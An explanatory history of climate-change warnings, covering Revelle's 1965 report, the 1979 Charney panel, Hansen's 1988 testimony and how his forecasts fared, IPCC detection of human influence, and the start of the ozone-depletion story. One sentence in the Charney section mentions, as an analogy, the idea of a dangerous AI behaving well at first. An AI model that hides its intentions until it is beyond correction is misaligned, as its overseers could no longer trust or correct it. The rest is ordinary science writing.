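In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers published a report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. Revelle was the lead author of its appendix on CO2. His main calculation in 1957 had assumed constant fuel use, but he and his colleagues now also considered growth of 3.2 and 5 percent a year. They expected CO2 to rise by 14 to 30 percent by 2000 and settled on 25 percent.

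They were much less sure about the warming. Using calculations by the physicist Fritz Möller, they estimated it at 0.6°C if the amount of water vapour in the air stays the same, and 4°C if relative humidity stays the same, because warmer air then carries more vapour. They thought Möller's method probably exaggerated the effect, and wrote that nobody could yet make a useful prediction of its size. They concluded that the extra CO2 "may be sufficient to produce measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate".

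The Charney report used the words "almost certainly" only for the stratosphere, forecasting cooling of perhaps 2°C at a height of 30 kilometres and 4°C at 40. This was its firmest forecast. Although it did not concern the air where people live, it was valuable because a cooling stratosphere is part of the pattern that identifies greenhouse warming.

The panel also acknowledged that the world had cooled by about 0.1°C between 1940 and 1960, although more than 40 percent of the CO2 increase from fuel had come in those years. It concluded that climatic "noise" had at least partly hidden any effect of CO2. To counter warming, it suggested floating small reflective particles on the oceans, for about $500 million a year, but its conclusions did not mention burning less fuel.

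### What Manabe and Wetherald added

Möller's method had a serious fault. The panel estimated that doubling CO2 would have about three times the effect of a 25 percent rise, so his high figure implied about 12°C for a doubling. His results also varied so much with small changes in the assumptions that in 1963 he called the CO2 theory of climate "very questionable", according to Carbon Brief's *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*.

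His mistake was to balance only the radiation at the ground. Warm, humid air sends back nearly as much infrared as the ground gives off, so ground that could lose heat only by radiating would have to warm enormously to get rid of a little more. Real ground also loses heat through evaporation and rising warm air. Callendar's critics had complained in 1938 that he left out the heat carried by rising air, and the same objection applied to this calculation 25 years later.

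In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated the warming from added carbon dioxide with a model that represented the global average atmosphere as a single column of air. *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, a review of this work, identifies three crucial ingredients: convection, fixed relative humidity, and a realistic treatment of how the gases absorb and emit infrared. Convection kept the fall in temperature with height near 6.5°C per kilometre, so the ground and the lower atmosphere warmed together until the planet radiated as much energy as it absorbed. Because relative humidity was fixed, water vapour increased as the air warmed, which nearly doubled the warming.

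In the single-column model, doubling CO2 caused about 2°C of warming, without the wide swings in Möller's results. But the model kept clouds fixed and had no geography or ocean currents. By 1975, Manabe and Wetherald had doubled CO2 in a three-dimensional model, in which high latitudes warmed most.

### Sawyer's forecast

In *Man-made Carbon Dioxide and the "Greenhouse" Effect* (1972), the British meteorologist John Sawyer expected 25 percent more CO2 and 0.6°C of warming by 2000. He cited Manabe and Wetherald, and putting their 2°C per doubling into the formula used earlier gives nearly the same warming, 2 × log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.64°C.

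The world warmed by about 0.5°C between the early 1970s and 2000. Neville Nicholls of Monash University called Sawyer's prediction "perhaps the most remarkable long-range forecast ever made", in a letter described in Physics Today's *Sawyer predicted global warming rate in 1972* (2007). Sawyer's accuracy was partly luck. He quoted estimates of 375 and 400 parts per million of CO2 for 2000, according to Skeptical Science's *Lessons from Past Climate Predictions*, and the actual level was about 370. If his baseline was the level at the time, roughly 325, CO2 rose by only 14 percent, and his method would have given less than 0.4°C. Gases he left out probably caused some of the remaining warming.

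The forecast did not get the direction of temperature change right by luck. Temperatures had, if anything, been falling for three decades, so anyone who extended that trend would have forecast a colder 2000.

### Smoke, sulphates and falling temperatures

In 1963 J. Murray Mitchell used records from nearly 200 weather stations to show that the world warmed from the 1880s to about 1940 and then cooled. By the early 1970s most scientists accepted that the cooling was real, though they understood it poorly. Satellites showed snow and ice spreading across the Northern Hemisphere, and parts of Asia and North America had severe winters in 1972 and 1973. Researchers did not notice until later in the decade that the Southern Hemisphere had been warming.

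Air pollution was a plausible cause of the decline. Smoke, dust and sulphates (particles that form from the sulphur in burning coal) reflect sunlight, and industry was producing more of them. Reid Bryson of the University of Wisconsin argued in 1968 that this pollution could explain the whole decline. Mitchell calculated that it could not, but accepted that its cooling might one day exceed the warming from CO2. In 1971 S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider estimated that four times as many particles could be enough to start an ice age. Critics soon found flaws, and refined calculations showed that Rasool and Schneider had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from CO2.

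The 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali provided a test of such calculations because it released a known quantity of particles into the air. James Hansen and his colleagues put the data into a model, which correctly reproduced the size and timing of the brief cooling that followed. In 1978 they concluded that greenhouse warming had become the stronger influence. Nobody had yet detected greenhouse warming, but this kind of model had now been tested successfully against a past event.

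Some of the ice-age talk concerned a much longer timescale. In 1976 James Hays and colleagues linked past ice ages to slow changes in the Earth's orbit and expected the ice to return over the next several thousand years. They said their forecast ignored the effects of burning fossil fuels.

These strands were still separate when Wallace Broecker (1975) argued in *Climatic change* that CO2 would turn the cooling into pronounced warming within a decade or so. He was open about the weak points of this strong warning, which assumed that man-made dust was unimportant and, by analogy with past swings, that a natural cooling was about to bottom out.

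People who distrust climate warnings often say that scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) tested this claim by searching journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 about the climate of the coming decades or century. It sorted 71 papers by whether they predicted, implied or supported future cooling or warming.

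| Papers, 1965–1979 | Number | Citations to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neutral | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

A paper that only estimated the effect of doubling CO2 counted as warming, and one that only estimated the effect of particles counted as cooling. The table therefore measures what scientists were studying as well as what they expected. Warming papers also had only a small lead at first, five to three up to 1971, and 31 of the 44 date from 1975 or later. A reader in 1971 had some reason to think the question was open, but by the end of the decade that would have been hard to believe. A 1977 survey of 24 eminent climatologists found that they leaned towards slight warming.

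The cooling story has lasted partly because of careless quotation. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 government report's forecast that the warm period would end and lead into the next glacial age. He left out the words "some 20,000 years from now" and the next sentence, which said that human interference had possibly, or even probably, already changed the pattern.

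### The panel and its models

In July 1979 nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, after the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how reliable the CO2 studies were. Jule Charney, a pioneer of climate modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the group, which included Bolin and the oceanographers Henry Stommel and Carl Wunsch. The board that convened them had picked people from outside its own membership in the hope of getting unbiased views.

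In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), Charney, Arakawa and colleagues narrowed their task to estimating how the climate would respond if CO2 doubled. Their main evidence was five runs of three-dimensional models, three by Manabe's group and two by Hansen's. Only one run had been published. Another was in a manuscript, a third was in a research proposal, and the panel learned of the other two privately. The panel set aside a British model because its makers had fixed sea surface temperatures in advance, which constrained the result the panel was trying to estimate.

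### From 4 watts to 3 degrees

Before turning to those runs, the panel worked through the problem with a formula that needs only a pencil:

ΔT = ΔQ / λ.

ΔQ is the extra heating from doubled CO2, which the panel put at about 4 watts per square metre, give or take 25 percent. λ is the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree it warms. Feedbacks that make it harder for the planet to shed heat reduce λ and so increase the warming.

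| Included in the calculation | λ (watts per square metre per °C) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation from a warmer planet | about 4 | 1°C |
| Extra water vapour as well | 2.0 ± 0.5 | 2°C |
| Melting snow and ice as well | 1.7 ± 0.8 | 2.4°C (range 1.6 to 4.5°C) |

The first row is the 1°C calculated earlier for a doubling of CO2 without extra water vapour. In the last row, dark ground and water replace bright snow and absorb more sunlight, which lowers λ by a further 0.3. Dividing 4 by 1.7 gives 2.4°C. Dividing 4 by 2.5 and by 0.9 gives the ends of the range, though the panel listed the second result, 4.4°C, as 4.5°C.

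The warming range is lopsided, even though the error in λ is symmetric, because each further reduction in λ adds more warming than the one before. Increasing λ by 0.8 lowers the warming by about 0.8°C, but decreasing λ by the same amount raises it by about 2°C.

Clouds were the weakest part of the calculation. Low clouds cool the surface by reflecting sunlight, and high ones probably warm it by trapping infrared. By the panel's figures, 1 percent more cloud at every level would cut the 4 watts to 3.6. The models treated clouds crudely, and the panel warned that adjusting a model to match existing clouds did not guarantee that it would respond correctly to more CO2.

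The panel's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C, came from three-dimensional models and a good deal of judgement. Manabe's runs gave about 2 to 3°C of warming, and Hansen's gave 3.5 and 3.9°C. The panel thought that Manabe's models probably gave too little warming, because they carried too little moisture to great heights and had snow and ice too close to the poles. Hansen's had the opposite faults. The panel therefore took 2°C as a lower bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's runs, as an upper bound. It then allowed another 0.5°C for error at the bottom and 1°C at the top, because high clouds were so uncertain.

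The panel called these bounds "at best informed guesses". Its summary gives a "probable error" of ±1.5°C. In statistics, that term strictly means an even chance that the true value lies within the range, but the panel never stated a probability. The match with the pencil calculation is reassuring, though both methods shared assumptions about moisture and neither could handle clouds. The panel put more weight on being able to explain the complex models' warming with simple physics.

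Charney and his colleagues also looked for reasons to expect almost no warming. They went through every known effect that might offset the warming from the extra moisture and found none strong enough, though they admitted they could never be sure they hadn't missed one. They also checked for overestimates. An interim report that year from another group of government advisers had put the direct heating at 6 to 8 watts, which the panel judged too high by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

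### Why waiting for proof could mean waiting too long

The Charney panel suggested that the ocean could delay warming by decades. Climate modellers usually assumed that only about the top 70 metres of the ocean exchanged heat quickly with the air, so the temperature would nearly catch up with a rise in CO2 in about a decade. But in the great subtropical gyres, winds push surface water together and force it down by 10 to 20 centimetres a day, over more than half the area of the ocean. The water that absorbs heat within a few decades could therefore hold nearly ten times as much heat as the top layer alone.

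The panel wrote that "we may not be given a warning" until there was so much CO2 in the air that appreciable climate change was inevitable. The delay in warming would not reduce its eventual size.

The panel's argument that the ocean would delay warming has a weakness, because it explains in advance why the predicted effect is missing. The claim that a dangerous AI would behave well at first has the same weakness. But the panel based its estimate of the delay on measurements, including how radioactive traces from nuclear tests spread through the ocean. The argument also implied that the missing heat was below the surface, where oceanographers could look for it.

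At first the ocean's heat capacity sets the pace of warming almost entirely, so early warming reveals little about the eventual amount. A rough calculation treats the sea as a single layer 700 metres deep covering the planet and doubles CO2 overnight. If the eventual warming is 1.6°C, the low end of the range the panel calculated by hand, the surface is about 0.7°C warmer after twenty years. If the eventual warming is 4.4°C, the high end, the surface is about 0.8°C warmer. Someone who waited for the warming to appear would have learned that the theory was right, but not whether to expect a manageable problem or a disaster.

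### The range today

*Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) compares the IPCC's current likely range of 2.5 to 4°C with the Charney panel's 1.5 to 4.5°C. The range is half as wide after four decades of work, and researchers have dropped more of the reassuring low values than of the alarming high ones.

Climate sensitivity is still uncertain. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) treats it as a central uncertainty and discusses a disputed attempt to estimate it from the climate's past variability. Estimates of sensitivity vary more among the newest generation of models than among the previous one, particularly because of clouds.

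*Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) used simulated measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat to test how well future observations could pin down climate sensitivity. Observations may pin it down by the end of the century if it is low, but even 80 more years of them would not do so efficiently if it is high. One reason may be that a more sensitive planet takes longer to approach its final temperature, as the rough calculation above suggests. If sensitivity is high, governments that had waited since 1979 to learn the size of the problem before acting could still be waiting in 2100.

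### What the panel did not claim

Charney and his colleagues did not say that anyone had detected greenhouse warming. They wrote that regional changes "may well be significant", but they did not predict them because nobody could yet do so adequately. Two models with similar averages could have very different monsoons. The report also gave no estimate of damage to harvests, coasts or economies.

The Charney report estimated that CO2 would double by about 2030 if fuel use grew by 4 percent a year, 15 to 20 years later if it grew by 2 percent, and well into the twenty-second century if it stayed constant. It did not predict which rate would occur. The 2030 date was much too early, since CO2 had reached only about 420 parts per million by the early 2020s, well short of double.

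The report contains no policy recommendation either. Its best-known sentence, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late", comes from the foreword by Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that convened the panel. Peterson and colleagues correctly credit the line to him, but they also write that the panel found that the potential damage was real and should not be ignored, which goes further than the panel did.

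Suomi's sentence also goes beyond what the panel had shown, which was that visible warming might come only after a large change was inevitable. Whether that would be too late depends on how much harm the change would do and what it would cost to prevent. In terms of the earlier rule, p × L × r > K, the panel had made a strong case that warming was probable (p), but it had not estimated the loss (L), the share of the loss that any measure would prevent (r), or the cost of the measure (K).

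## Hansen's 1988 testimony and the later confirmation

The Charney panel expected about 3°C of warming from a doubling of CO2 but did not claim that anyone had detected warming yet. James Hansen, whose model runs had supplied the top of the panel's range, made that claim nine years later, on 23 June 1988, when he told a Senate committee that greenhouse warming had begun. He testified during a severe drought, with the temperature in Washington near 100°F (38°C). People who cite climate change as a warning that proved right often have this hearing in mind, but many misremember what he said.

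### What Hansen claimed

Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, the transcript of the hearing, drew three conclusions:

1. The Earth was warmer in 1988 than at any time in the instrumental record, which covered about 100 years.
2. The warming was now large enough to ascribe to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence".
3. In his computer simulations, the greenhouse effect was already large enough to begin changing the odds of extreme events such as summer heat waves.

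Hansen defined a hot summer as one hot enough to rank among the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980, so the chance of one in those years was 33 percent. His model put the chance at 40 to 60 percent in the late 1980s, and at 55 to 70 percent for Washington by the 1990s. He told the senators that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect.

Hansen's famous figure of 99 percent was his confidence that the warming was a real trend. He put the probability of such a large warming by chance at about 1 percent. But a real trend can have a natural cause, and he gave no number for the greenhouse effect's role. He said that the more detailed signs of the effect, such as a cooling stratosphere, were "at best just beginning to emerge".

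Reporters and later writers blurred this distinction. The Associated Press reported that Hansen saw only a 1 percent chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases, though it correctly noted that he did not blame the gases for the drought. Twenty years later, Craig (2008) wrote in Columbia University's alumni magazine that he had been 99 percent certain that pollution was causing droughts and heat waves. Even RealClimate (2018), a website run by climate scientists, applied the 99 percent figure to human-caused warming. Admirers of the warning have therefore made it sound more certain than it was.

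### Where the 99 percent came from

Hansen explained in *1988* (2021), a draft chapter of his memoirs, that global temperature varies from year to year around its 30-year average with a standard deviation (the typical size of the swings) of 0.13°C. By 1988 the world had warmed by about 0.4°C, or three standard deviations. If yearly temperatures follow a bell curve, a year that warm would occur by chance about one time in 1,000, so Hansen's figure of 1 percent was somewhat conservative.

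The weakness is that 30 years of data contain little information about slower natural swings. If these add a standard deviation of 0.2°C, the combined standard deviation is √(0.13² + 0.2²), or about 0.24°C. A warming of 0.4°C is then only 1.7 standard deviations and would occur by chance about one time in 20.

Hansen also treated the 1 percent chance of seeing so much warming without a real trend as the chance that there was no real trend. The chance that there was no trend depends partly on how plausible a trend was beforehand. If a real trend would produce this much warming half the time, someone who had put the probability of a trend at 50 percent should have become 98 percent confident in it, while someone who had put it at 10 percent should have become only 85 percent confident.

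Hansen had good reason to start with high odds that greenhouse gases were causing the warming. If climate sensitivity was at least 3 to 4°C, the measured rise in greenhouse gases since 1958 should have warmed the world by almost 0.2°C per decade, close to what had happened. Satellites had shown little change in the Sun's output since the late 1970s, and the cooling from volcanic eruptions lasted only a few years. His confidence therefore rested in large part on theory, and someone who looked only at the temperature record could reasonably have been less sure.

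### Colleagues who thought the claim premature

On the morning of the hearing, Hansen attended a meeting at NASA headquarters. By Hansen's account, Ichtiaque Rasool, whose 1971 paper with Stephen Schneider had raised the prospect of an ice age, told the room that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have detected human-made warming. Hansen replied that he knew one who was about to.

Hansen's published work was more cautious than his testimony. He and seven co-authors described the model in *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, August 1988). They warned that it was not yet certain that the greenhouse effect had caused the warmth of the 1980s, according to *There was a warning about climate change in 1988. It was right*, a Bloomberg column reprinted by ThePrint.

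In May 1989 climate scientists discussed the testimony at a workshop in Amherst, Massachusetts. Richard Kerr reported on it for *Science* under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". Kerr found that the critics objected to Hansen leaving out "the appropriate qualifiers" for such an imprecise science, though they did not think him demonstrably wrong. One scientist told Kerr that in a secret ballot most people there would say greenhouse warming was probably under way. Another was bothered that a colleague was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

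These quotations come from Hansen's memoir, and he had reason to choose ones that flattered him. If they are representative, though, he and his critics disagreed less about the climate than about how confident a scientist should sound in public. Hansen attributes his colleagues' caution to incentives. Peer and grant reviewers quickly penalize scientists for false alarms, he says, but nobody punishes them for warning too late. Thierer, the critic of technology panics, claims instead that pessimists are seldom held to account. Both could be right, since Thierer is describing public debate and Hansen the scientific profession.

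Jerome Namias, whom Hansen calls the most respected weather forecaster in the country, insisted that the drought had nothing to do with the greenhouse effect. Hansen had told the senators that the Atlantic off the East Coast would warm more slowly than the land, which would build up high pressure and send hot air into the Midwest. He later admitted that raising this was a mistake, because his model was too coarse to analyse one region reliably. Decades later, models that simulated ocean currents showed that part of the Atlantic warming faster than average.

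Wallace Broecker asked Hansen for a written clarification to read out at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences. Hansen refused because he disagreed with Namias's view that there was no connection at all, and because he feared that press attention to even a minor flaw would cast doubt on the whole testimony. He may have been right politically, but a clarification would have helped people separate his well-supported claims from a speculative one.

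In January 1989 The New York Times reported on its front page a study that found no warming trend in the 48 contiguous states since 1895. Tom Karl, a co-author of the study, then worked with Hansen to correct the station records for distortions such as the heat of growing cities. They found that the United States had warmed by 0.26°C per century, half the global rate. The 48 states cover only 1.5 percent of the planet's surface, so a difference of that size was not surprising.

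### What the IPCC was waiting for

In the IPCC's first report, published in 1990, Wigley and Barnett's chapter *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations* set a stricter test for detection than Hansen's. It required scientists to attribute at least part of the warming to greenhouse gases before claiming detection, which combined what are now usually two steps, detection and attribution. Wigley and Barnett cited Hansen's 1988 paper as one of several that claimed a statistically significant warming trend, and explained that such a trend was not enough because the climate had changed as much and as fast before the twentieth century. Hansen was among the chapter's contributors.

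Wigley had helped simulate 100,000 years of climate driven only by random yearly disturbances. The ocean accumulated these disturbances into slow temperature drifts of up to 0.3°C per century, while the measured warming over the past century was 0.3 to 0.6°C.

Wigley and Barnett also showed that the temperature record was a poor guide to the size of the danger. If natural influences and other human ones had roughly cancelled each other out, the warming so far implied a climate sensitivity of 1 to 2°C. If they had added to the warming, sensitivity could be below 1°C, and if they had offset some of it, above 4°C.

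The IPCC concluded that unequivocal detection was "not likely for a decade or more". In 1981 Tom Wigley and Phil Jones had already written that the effects of CO2 might not be detectable until about 2000, and that by then a climate change larger than any in the past century could be unavoidable (cited in Mason 2012, *Two Centuries of Climate Science*). In 1990 Wigley and Barnett wrote that the failure to detect the effect did not mean the theory was wrong. Their caution was about what scientists could prove, and it gave governments no reason to be less concerned.

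### One fingerprint worked through

Wigley and Barnett called global average temperature an inadequate indicator because many things can warm a planet. They recommended looking for a fingerprint of greenhouse warming, and the clearest one is a lower atmosphere that warms while the stratosphere cools.

Ozone in the stratosphere heats the air by absorbing ultraviolet sunlight, and CO2 removes much of that heat by emitting infrared. Adding CO2 makes the stratosphere lose heat faster, so it cools while the ground warms. A brighter Sun would warm both. The particles from a large volcanic eruption cool the ground and warm the stratosphere.

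The following invented numbers show how scientists use the pattern to divide up the blame:

| Temperature change | Lower atmosphere | Upper stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit of CO2 influence | +1.0°C | −2.0°C |
| Per unit of solar influence | +1.0°C | +0.5°C |
| Observed | +0.6°C | −1.0°C |

If C is the amount of CO2 influence and S the amount of solar influence, then

C + S = 0.6

−2C + 0.5S = −1.0

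The solution is C = 0.52 and S = 0.08, so CO2 caused 0.52°C of the 0.6°C of warming. The first equation alone, which uses only the lower atmosphere, is consistent with any split between the two.

Real studies compare temperatures at many places and heights. To check that chance could not produce the match, researchers run climate models for long periods without human influence and see how often natural swings resemble the fingerprint. This step depends on the models having realistic natural swings. Including the stratosphere helps because natural swings rarely warm the lower atmosphere while cooling the stratosphere for decades.

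The pattern has since appeared in satellite records. In *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) write that scientists can identify it with high confidence, and they reject a contrary claim in a US Department of Energy report. They also write that climate models can reproduce even the weaker cooling of the lower stratosphere in the early twenty-first century.

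Ben Santer, Susan Solomon and three colleagues had earlier asked when scientists could have found the fingerprint with modern instruments. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century* (2025), they assumed accurate measurements of the atmosphere from 1860 onwards and simulated them with current models. The cooling of the middle and upper stratosphere would have stood out by about 1885. With measurements from the northern mid-latitudes alone, it would have stood out by 1894, two years before Arrhenius published his calculation.

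CO2 rose by only about 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. That was enough to produce a detectable signal in the upper stratosphere, because CO2 cools that layer strongly and natural swings there look quite different. Nearer the ground, human and natural patterns are more alike, and the warming signal emerges only in the second half of the twentieth century, the researchers explain in Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*.

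Nobody can check the date of 1885 directly, because it depends on models of both the human signal and the natural swings. Still, the result suggests that how early people can confirm a theoretical risk depends on where they look and what instruments they have. The early sign was also harmless in itself, so without the theory people would have had little reason to look for it.

### From "not likely" to "unequivocal"

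Over the next three decades the IPCC strengthened its wording in steps. *On human fingerprints of climate change* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2025), a set of lecture slides, lists several of the IPCC's conclusions.

| IPCC report | Conclusion | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection "not likely for a decade or more" | None |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None |
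| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | Above 66% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century | Above 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the dominant cause of that warming | Above 95% |
| 2021 | It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as fact |

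The IPCC's claims differ in content as well as in confidence. In 1995 it claimed only that a human influence was discernible. From 2001 it claimed that greenhouse gases or people had caused most of the recent warming. In 2021 its best estimate was that people had caused about 1.1°C of warming since the late nineteenth century, which was practically all of the warming observed.

The 1995 sentence led critics to accuse Santer, the lead author of the underlying chapter, and his colleagues of "scientific cleansing", meaning that they had removed doubts from the text. Santer replied on RealClimate (2010) that important caveats had reached the summary for policymakers. The summary did warn that the signal was "still emerging from the noise of natural variability", which is close to what Hansen had said about the detailed patterns in 1988.

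Hansen's claim looks sound in retrospect. RealClimate compared observed temperatures with a later model's simulations of a world with only natural influences. Temperatures had left the natural range by about 1978, and every year after 1985 was more than three standard deviations above it, even when the estimate of natural swings was doubled. But nobody had that model in 1988. RealClimate grants that estimates of natural swings were poorer then and that Hansen was "going out on a little bit of a limb". He was right about the warming but could not yet show it to the standard his critics wanted.

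### How the forecasts turned out

Hansen also showed the senators how much warming his model projected under three scenarios for greenhouse gases. RealClimate compared the projections with the warming observed from 1984, about when his team ran the simulations, to 2017.

| Scenario | Assumption | Warming per decade | Forcing, compared with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Emissions keep growing at the rates of the 1970s and 1980s | 0.33°C | Almost double |
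| B | Forcing rises by about the same amount each year | 0.28°C | 20 to 30% too high |
| C | Drastic cuts end the growth of greenhouse gases by 2000 | 0.16°C | About 40% too low |
| Observed | | 0.19 to 0.21°C | |

Hansen and his colleagues had called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible. It projected warming 33 to 47 percent faster than observed, depending on the temperature record. Hausfather and colleagues put the excess at 54 percent for the years from 1988.

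If Scenario B's forcing was 25 percent too high and warming is proportional to forcing, the assumed greenhouse gas levels account for most of the overshoot, and the model itself overestimated warming by only about 7 to 18 percent. This fits RealClimate's suggestion that a climate sensitivity of about 3.6°C would have matched the observations better than the model's 4.2°C.

The largest error in scenario B's gases concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that trap heat and damage the ozone layer. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, four years before governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. According to RealClimate, the forcing in B would have been "spot on" without the excess CFCs. The warming forecast was therefore too high partly because governments had acted on a different warning, about the ozone layer. Anyone who judges the forecast on temperature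 alone will count that action as the forecaster's mistake.

Critics judged Hansen's forecasts much more harshly. The climatologist Patrick Michaels told Congress that they were wrong by 300 percent, using a graph from which he had erased scenarios B and C. Skeptical Science quotes a version of the argument in which the model's prediction of 0.45°C of warming between 1988 and 1997 was "an astounding failure" because thermometers recorded 0.11°C.

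Nine years was also too short a test. Single-year temperatures vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.13°C, so the difference between two years has a standard deviation of about 0.18°C, nearly as much as a decade of warming. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines also cooled the world for a time, and scenario A included no such eruption.

The forecasts looked doubtful again around 2012, after a decade in which temperatures had barely risen. Gavin Schmidt, who succeeded Hansen at his NASA institute, told the Bloomberg columnist that scientists proposed explanations ranging from the oceans to errors in the data. The discussion stopped after the three warmest years on record occurred in a row.

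RealClimate also tested the scenarios against a simple forecast that temperatures would stay at their 1964–1983 average. All three scenarios did better, including the extreme ones. This test is harder than it sounds, because a forecast of no change would have done best on the record available at the time.

The warming has continued. The World Meteorological Organization estimates that 2024, the warmest year on record, was about 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 average, and that 2025 was about 1.4°C above it. An El Niño can make a single year unusually hot, so scientists estimate long-term warming separately. The organization's long-term estimates for 2024 ranged from 1.34 to 1.41°C, so one year above 1.5°C did not mean the world had passed the Paris Agreement limit.

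### What the testimony did to climate politics

According to Hansen, the 99 percent figure astonished some of the senators, and Timothy Wirth, who was presiding, seemed to expect a backlash from scientists. Wirth argued that energy conservation and alternative energy were worth pursuing regardless of how certain the science was. Pete Domenici asked whether small steps, such as better efficiency, were the right way to begin, and the scientists who focused on policy seemed to agree.

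In May 1989 the White House budget office altered Hansen's written testimony for another hearing. It inserted statements that his projections were not "reliable predictions" and that the relative role of human activities was unknown. Hansen told Senator Al Gore, who made the changes public, and The New York Times put the story on its front page. Within a week the administration announced that it would seek a climate treaty.

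President George H. W. Bush signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and the Senate ratified it that year. Hansen credits Gore's pressure, though he says Bush's administration fought to make the treaty as weak as possible in practice. Governments had therefore agreed in principle to prevent dangerous climate change three years before the IPCC found a discernible human influence, and later confirmation did not make emissions fall.

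An essay in the magazine Asterisk faults the politics that followed the testimony. Diplomats modeled climate agreements on the treaties that had worked for whaling and CFCs. But CFCs were produced in small volumes and often had easy substitutes, whereas fossil fuels supplied about 90 percent of the world's primary energy in 1990 and still supply 87 percent. When the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 failed, campaigners turned to targets such as 350 parts per million of CO2 and 1.5°C of warming, which the essay calls "fundamentally made-up" because no sudden change happens at those levels.

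The essay does not dispute that people are warming the planet, but it argues that advocates replaced an honest argument about risk with claims of certainty. In its view, uncertainty about how bad warming will be is reason enough to cut emissions and prepare. It objects especially to studies that calculate how much climate change contributed to a single heat wave or flood. One such study found that warming had made an Indian heat wave 30 times more likely, though according to the essay it made the heat wave only about one degree hotter. Both figures can be true, because a small shift in the average greatly raises the chance of rare extremes. Hansen made the same point on television a few days after the 1988 hearing, when he compared the old climate to a die with two red sides for hot summers and the climate at the end of the century to a die with four.

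Asterisk overstates how much began with Hansen. Governments were already preparing the IPCC before he spoke, and he would not blame a particular drought on warming. The essay also notes that the carbon intensity of the world's energy fell faster before 1988, when nuclear and hydroelectric power were growing quickly, than it did afterward. But much of that nuclear construction was a response to the oil shocks of the 1970s, so the slower decline after 1988 is weak evidence that the testimony, or the politics it encouraged, did harm.

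## Ozone depletion, a warning from chemistry confirmed in about a decade

The limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that made Hansen's middle scenario less accurate grew out of a separate warning. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that these chemicals would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, though nobody had yet measured any loss. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss over Antarctica, and by early 1988 researchers had established that chlorine from CFCs was causing it. Confirming the warning took about 14 years, compared with about a century for greenhouse warming.

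Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. At ground-level pressure, the ozone above a typical place would form a layer only about 3 millimetres thick, or 300 Dobson units.

### The argument of 1974

CFCs hardly react with anything. They don't burn or poison people, so manufacturers used them as coolants in refrigerators and propellants in spray cans, and most of them eventually escaped into the air. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found them in ocean air far from any factory and wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. The amount in the air roughly matched everything industry had ever produced, so nothing seemed to be removing them.

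Molina and Rowland asked what eventually would. Rain could not, because CFCs barely dissolve in water. Hydroxyl, a reactive molecule that destroys many other pollutants, does not attack them. Sunlight near the ground does not break them up either, because they don't absorb the wavelengths that get through the ozone layer. Higher up, CFCs meet ultraviolet light of 175 to 220 nanometres, which breaks off a chlorine atom. For one common CFC the reaction is

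CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The remaining fragment soon releases more chlorine. Because air mixes upwards slowly, Molina and Rowland calculated that a CFC molecule would last 40 to 150 years. That lifetime determines how much builds up if companies keep releasing CFCs at a constant rate:

amount at balance = yearly release × average lifetime.

In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of CFCs. If CFCs lasted an average of 50 years, the amount would level off at fifty years' worth, or ten times as much, and if they lasted 150 years, at thirty times as much.

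Once free, the chlorine attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

First the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which produces another molecule of ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine, so it can repeat the cycle. The free oxygen atom would probably have formed new ozone, so each cycle leaves about two fewer ozone molecules without using up the chlorine.

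The chain reaction stops when a chlorine atom takes hydrogen from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone. By Molina and Rowland's figures, a chlorine atom could react with ozone 1,000 to 10,000 times for each time it reacted with methane. Hydroxyl can then free the chlorine from hydrogen chloride, and the chain reaction resumes. It ends permanently only when the chlorine drifts down to the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out. Other reactions rebuild some of the ozone, but a common estimate is that one chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules.

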